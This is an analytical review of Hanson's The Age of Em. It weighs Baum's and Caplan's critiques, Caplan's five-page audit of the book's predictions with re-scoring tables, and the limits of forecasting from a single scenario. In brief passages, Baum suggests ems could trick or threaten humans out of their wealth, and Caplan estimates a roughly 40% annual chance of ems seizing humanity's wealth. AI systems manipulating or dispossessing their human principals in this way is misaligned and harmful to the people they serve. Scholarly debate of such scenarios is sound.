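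Hanson's list of variations also treats separately some changes that would probably happen together. A cap on copies per original would create many more clans and break up the big ones. Cities would shrink if total labour fell. Enforcing the cap would take stronger governance, probably worldwide. A realistic law against copying would therefore change four or five items on the list at once, and brief remarks on each item can't cover the combination.

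Hanson's predictions of a long working day, farmers' values and unprofitable slavery all start from the low wages he derives in chapter 12. In the *Introduction*, he invites readers to skip around because sections only rarely depend much on earlier ones. That may be true of how easy the sections are to follow, but not of these predictions.

### Baum's review

The risk researcher Seth Baum also noticed that the book gives little space to variations on its baseline scenario. He accepts the method, though, and reads the baseline as a scenario that represents many similar ones and that other analysts can vary. Hanson had written that professional futurists seemed to treat building a single straightforward scenario as taboo, and that they usually prefer a few story-like scenarios covering the main uncertainties. Baum replies that in his experience futurists are open to many approaches.

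Baum has more doubts about the details. He finds some of Hanson's extrapolations strained and thinks some reflect Hanson's tastes. Readers learn little about ems from the pages on combinatorial auctions and on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Those pages read more like advice for society today. Baum also thinks Hanson is too hopeful that humans who own part of the em economy will keep their wealth, since far more capable ems could trick or threaten them into giving it up. He calls the book's support for creating ems tenuous and possibly dangerous. Overall, he still judges the book favourably, as by far the most detailed account of an em world and a useful baseline for further work.

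Baum's remark that different authors would often reach different conclusions points to a second way for a prediction to fail. It might not follow from the premises, even if they are all true. One could test for this by giving several people the same premises and comparing their predictions. Hanson suggested something similar during his argument with Caplan, but only as a thought experiment.

### Would ems be docile?

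Caplan's main objection concerns who gets copied. Hanson predicts ems' behavior from human behavior, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. In his first critique, for Econlib (2016), Caplan asks why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. If they did, he argues, most of the book's detail would be roughly the opposite of what would happen. In another Econlib post, he calls it silly to discuss such ems' love lives and religion.

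Caplan also expects employers to use threats. Hanson had argued that pain can't be a very useful motivator in modern jobs, because employers hardly ever use it. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if employers did, but slaves can't. In a second post for Econlib (2016), he gives the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and produced a bomb quickly. Hanson pointed out that Soviet and Nazi slaves weren't known for high productivity. Caplan agrees, but says that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies and that output wasn't a priority.

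Caplan also argues that past slave owners often added rewards to their threats because they didn't know how much each slave could produce. An owner who promised to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of the workforce. With ems, Caplan suggests, an owner could run a few dozen copies of the same em, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, see what they achieve, and then demand the same from every other copy.

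This would probably work best on spurs, who start from the same saved state and do similar short tasks. It works much less well on an em whose job keeps changing. Peter McCluskey objected in the comments that owners would have such good information only if an em's tasks stayed fairly uniform for long periods.

In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect good treatment as ems or be killed against their will. This reply is strong for the first ems but weaker for copies made once the files exist.

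Hanson summarised Caplan's view as saying that all ems would be complete slaves with no human personality. Caplan corrected him, saying that a large majority would effectively be slaves and have little human personality.

None of this calls low wages into question. Hanson and Caplan both expect free copying to make workers cheap, and they disagree about what employers would then do to them. Bill Woolsey, an Econlib reader, came closer to challenging the wage premise. He argued that Malthus's theory relies on sexual desire to keep the population growing, and asked why ems would want there to be as many ems as possible. Employers don't need to want that, since each copy only has to earn more than it costs to run. Woolsey had earlier asked what all these ems would produce. Hanson took low wages for granted when he answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what it needs to subsist,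 which for ems means computers, energy and cooling.

### Asking for a score

Hanson wanted Caplan to assess the whole book. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, he explains that the book makes hundreds of forecasts, so any expert can find some that look wrong, and readers who hear about a few disagreements can't judge the rest. He asked Caplan to imagine giving a large sample of tenured social scientists the same task, which was to assume the em scenario and make as many forecasts as possible using simple, widely accepted theories. He then asked how his own forecasts would rank against theirs in accuracy and number.

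In a 2016 Econlib reply, Caplan put Hanson at about the 20th percentile for the accuracy of his claims and at the 99th, or even the 99.9th, for their number. He said the entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard theory predicts this. He argued that if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong. He wished Hanson had spent far more time defending the book's foundations.

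Hanson couldn't see how most of the book depended on docility, at least within the usual range of human personalities. He gave these examples of results that he thought it wouldn't affect:

- Fast population growth pushes wages down and economic growth up.
- The length of a useful career depends on an em's speed.
- Traffic congestion affects the size of cities.
- Delays in virtual meetings depend on how fast minds run.
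- Employers often use spurs.
- Training a few ems and copying them many times is cheap.

This reply to Caplan is mostly convincing. Docile tax lawyers notice the same delays as stubborn ones, for example. But low wages and fast growth result from free copying, so even if docility doesn't affect them, they can still be the first things to change under a law against copying. Spurs are also less robust than the list suggests, since they lose much of their advantage if wages are high and the law limits only working hours.

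### Five random pages

Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan limited himself to the three of the book's six parts that cover economics, organisation and sociology, and a random number generator gave him pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. On Bet On It, he quoted passages from each page and commented on them. He admitted that he didn't quite know how to score the result, but lowered his estimate from 90% wrong to 80%.

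Hanson did his own count on Overcoming Bias and found 23 quoted passages, though he thought the pages contained about 35 claims and didn't know how Caplan had chosen among them. He set four aside: one where they disagreed over the word "participate", one that Caplan said he couldn't judge, and two that Hanson thought Caplan had misread. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%.

Six of the 12 disagreements were about whether ems would be robot-like. Caplan didn't think robot-like ems would form clans, have much personality, disagree with their copies or make excuses to get out of things. Hanson calculated that without these six he would be only 31% wrong. The other six concerned cities, human wealth, computer security and innovation. Caplan asked, for instance, why computer viruses wouldn't trouble ems the way germs trouble us, and Hanson pointed to operating systems with a core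 that programmers can prove is secure.

The score depends heavily on how one counts:

| What counts as wrong | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that Caplan didn't clearly accept | 19 of 23 | 83% |
| His 12 disagreements and the four passages set aside | 16 of 23 | 70% |
| His 12 disagreements, leaving out the four | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| The same, leaving out the six about robot-like ems | 6 of 13 | 46% |
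| The same, but counting those six as right | 6 of 19 | 31% (Hanson rounds down) |

Only the first row reaches Caplan's 80%, and it counts three passages against Hanson that Caplan had marked as very vague but "ok". Hanson's 31% is too favorable to Hanson, because it depends on Caplan accepting all six passages if he had pictured ems as more human.

It also overlooks an agreement that depends on docility. Caplan accepted a passage expressing the hope that ems will leave humans alone, as we leave retirees alone, but only on the assumption that ems are robot-like. Without that assumption he would presumably reject it, which would raise Hanson's 31% to 37%. His first critique had argued that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance over one human year would be around 40%, because so many em generations would pass.

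Caplan and Hanson also judged the forecasts by different standards. Hanson asked whether each one followed from accepted academic theory, given his premises, while Caplan mostly asked whether he found it believable. Hanson complained that he had cited dozens of articles on what makes workers productive while Caplan had cited none, and he asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who were robot-like in Caplan's sense. Hanson has the better evidence on docility, although studies of free workers can't settle how slaves would perform.

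The audit therefore tested one premise, em motivation. Neither of them asked how the passages would change if wages were high. Caplan even agreed without comment that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems, one of the predictions that depend most on cheap em labour.

### The same passages, sorted by what they depend on

Anyone can reuse the 23 passages to test the wage premise, by asking whether each depends mainly on speed, copying, low pay or the selection of productive people. One rater's sorting gives this result:

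| Group | Passages | What they cover | Caplan disagreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-based | 10 | Faster growth, copied teams, clan size, identity among copies, brand loyalty | 5 |
| Speed-based | 5 | Big cities and their effects, humans too slow to take part | 2 |
| Wage-based | 3 | Less product variety, humans unable to earn wages, redistribution among retired humans | 1 |
| Selection-based | 1 | The falling human share of wealth | 1 |
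| None of these | 4 | Secure computers, small innovations, no physical illness, humans as retirees | 3 |

The passage on product variety was hard to classify. Hanson argues on page 189 that innovations will spread faster because the em economy offers fewer varieties of each product. He expects less variety partly because competition favours simple, functional goods and partly because poor ems care less about variety. High wages would remove the second reason, so the passage counts as wage-based. A rater who thought competition mattered more would classify it differently.

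The four city passages were harder to sort. They are counted as speed-based because the case for ems sharing a city at all depends mostly on signal delays that only fast ems notice. By their wording alone they would belong in the last row, since the traffic argument on page 216 requires only that ems are software.

Hanson expects the human share of wealth to fall because humans are less able and less patient investors than ems. The difference in ability comes from selection, but the prediction also depends on wages. High wages might make the human share fall sooner, because well-paid ems could save and invest.

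Only three of the 23 passages depend mainly on low pay, or five counting those on growth and human wealth, where pay plausibly also matters. The number of passages that fail depends more on the kind of restriction than on these two borderline cases. If the law allowed only ten copies of each original human, most of the ten passages that depend on copying would fail too, bringing the total to as many as 13. If it instead capped total labour with tradable permits, clans could still have a million members each, and most of those ten passages would hold.

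These counts are weak evidence about the book as a whole. Three of the 23 passages depend on low pay, but even if the passages were independent random draws, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 32%. They aren't independent, because passages on the same page usually share a subject. Eight of the ten copy-based passages come from pages 241 and 304, which are both largely about clans. None of the five pages deals with how wages are set, working hours or farmers' values, where low pay matters most. One more page on working hours could have doubled the wage-based count.

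Some passages are also too vague to test. For example, it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the claim that larger cities "could allow great increases in social complexity", whatever the wage. Another passage only sums up the page, where two kinds of em live differently from us and from each other. A more reliable test would use several raters, many more pages, and a list of specific claims agreed before scoring began.

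### What can a count of predictions show?

Even a much better count would still weight every prediction equally. On Caplan's five pages, the prediction that ems will stay loyal to brands counts as much as the prediction that humans without assets may starve. An author could also raise the score by adding safe predictions. If a book made 100 forecasts and got 40 wrong, adding 100 more that were almost certain to be right would about halve its error rate without making the original forecasts any more accurate.

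Readers also can't tell from an average accuracy score whether a book's predictions would fail separately or, because they share premises, all together. Suppose 20 predictions all follow from low wages, and there is a 50% chance that wages will be low. Either all 20 will come true or none will, for an average of ten. If the 20 predictions were unrelated and each had a 50% chance, the average would still be ten, but the number that came true would fall between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time.

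Adding details also makes a scenario less likely to be true as a whole. If a book made 300 independent forecasts and each had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only about 5%. *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, a post on the blog of the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, describes a standard criticism of scenario planning, which is that details make a story more convincing but less probable. Scenario planners usually reply that readers should take each story only as one of a set. Hanson's book has just one detailed scenario, so he needs a different defence.

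Hanson accepts the arithmetic. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, he puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He argues that a scenario can still guide people if the real future resembles it, and expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% whether or not they do. He also wanted a simple baseline because variations are easiest to work out from one.

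Starting with a single scenario seems reasonable, because it let Hanson check his conclusions against one another, for instance by asking how fast an em must run to have a stable career in an economy that doubles every month. With five scenarios, he would have had to do this five times. But because the conclusions depend on one another, an error in one can lead to errors in others. If the economy doubled only once a year, the career argument for running at 1,000 times human speed would mostly disappear. The 30% figure is also hard to evaluate, because almost any analysis might prove useful to somebody.

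Sandberg suggests starting with plausible changes to the scenario's parameters to test how robust it is, and asks what the smallest change is that would transform the outcome. For example, he asks what it would take to make lives precious or to make change slow. Restricting copying could do both. A permit that covers a whole career gives employers and clans good reason to keep its holder running, and a fixed limit on labour eventually ends the fast growth.
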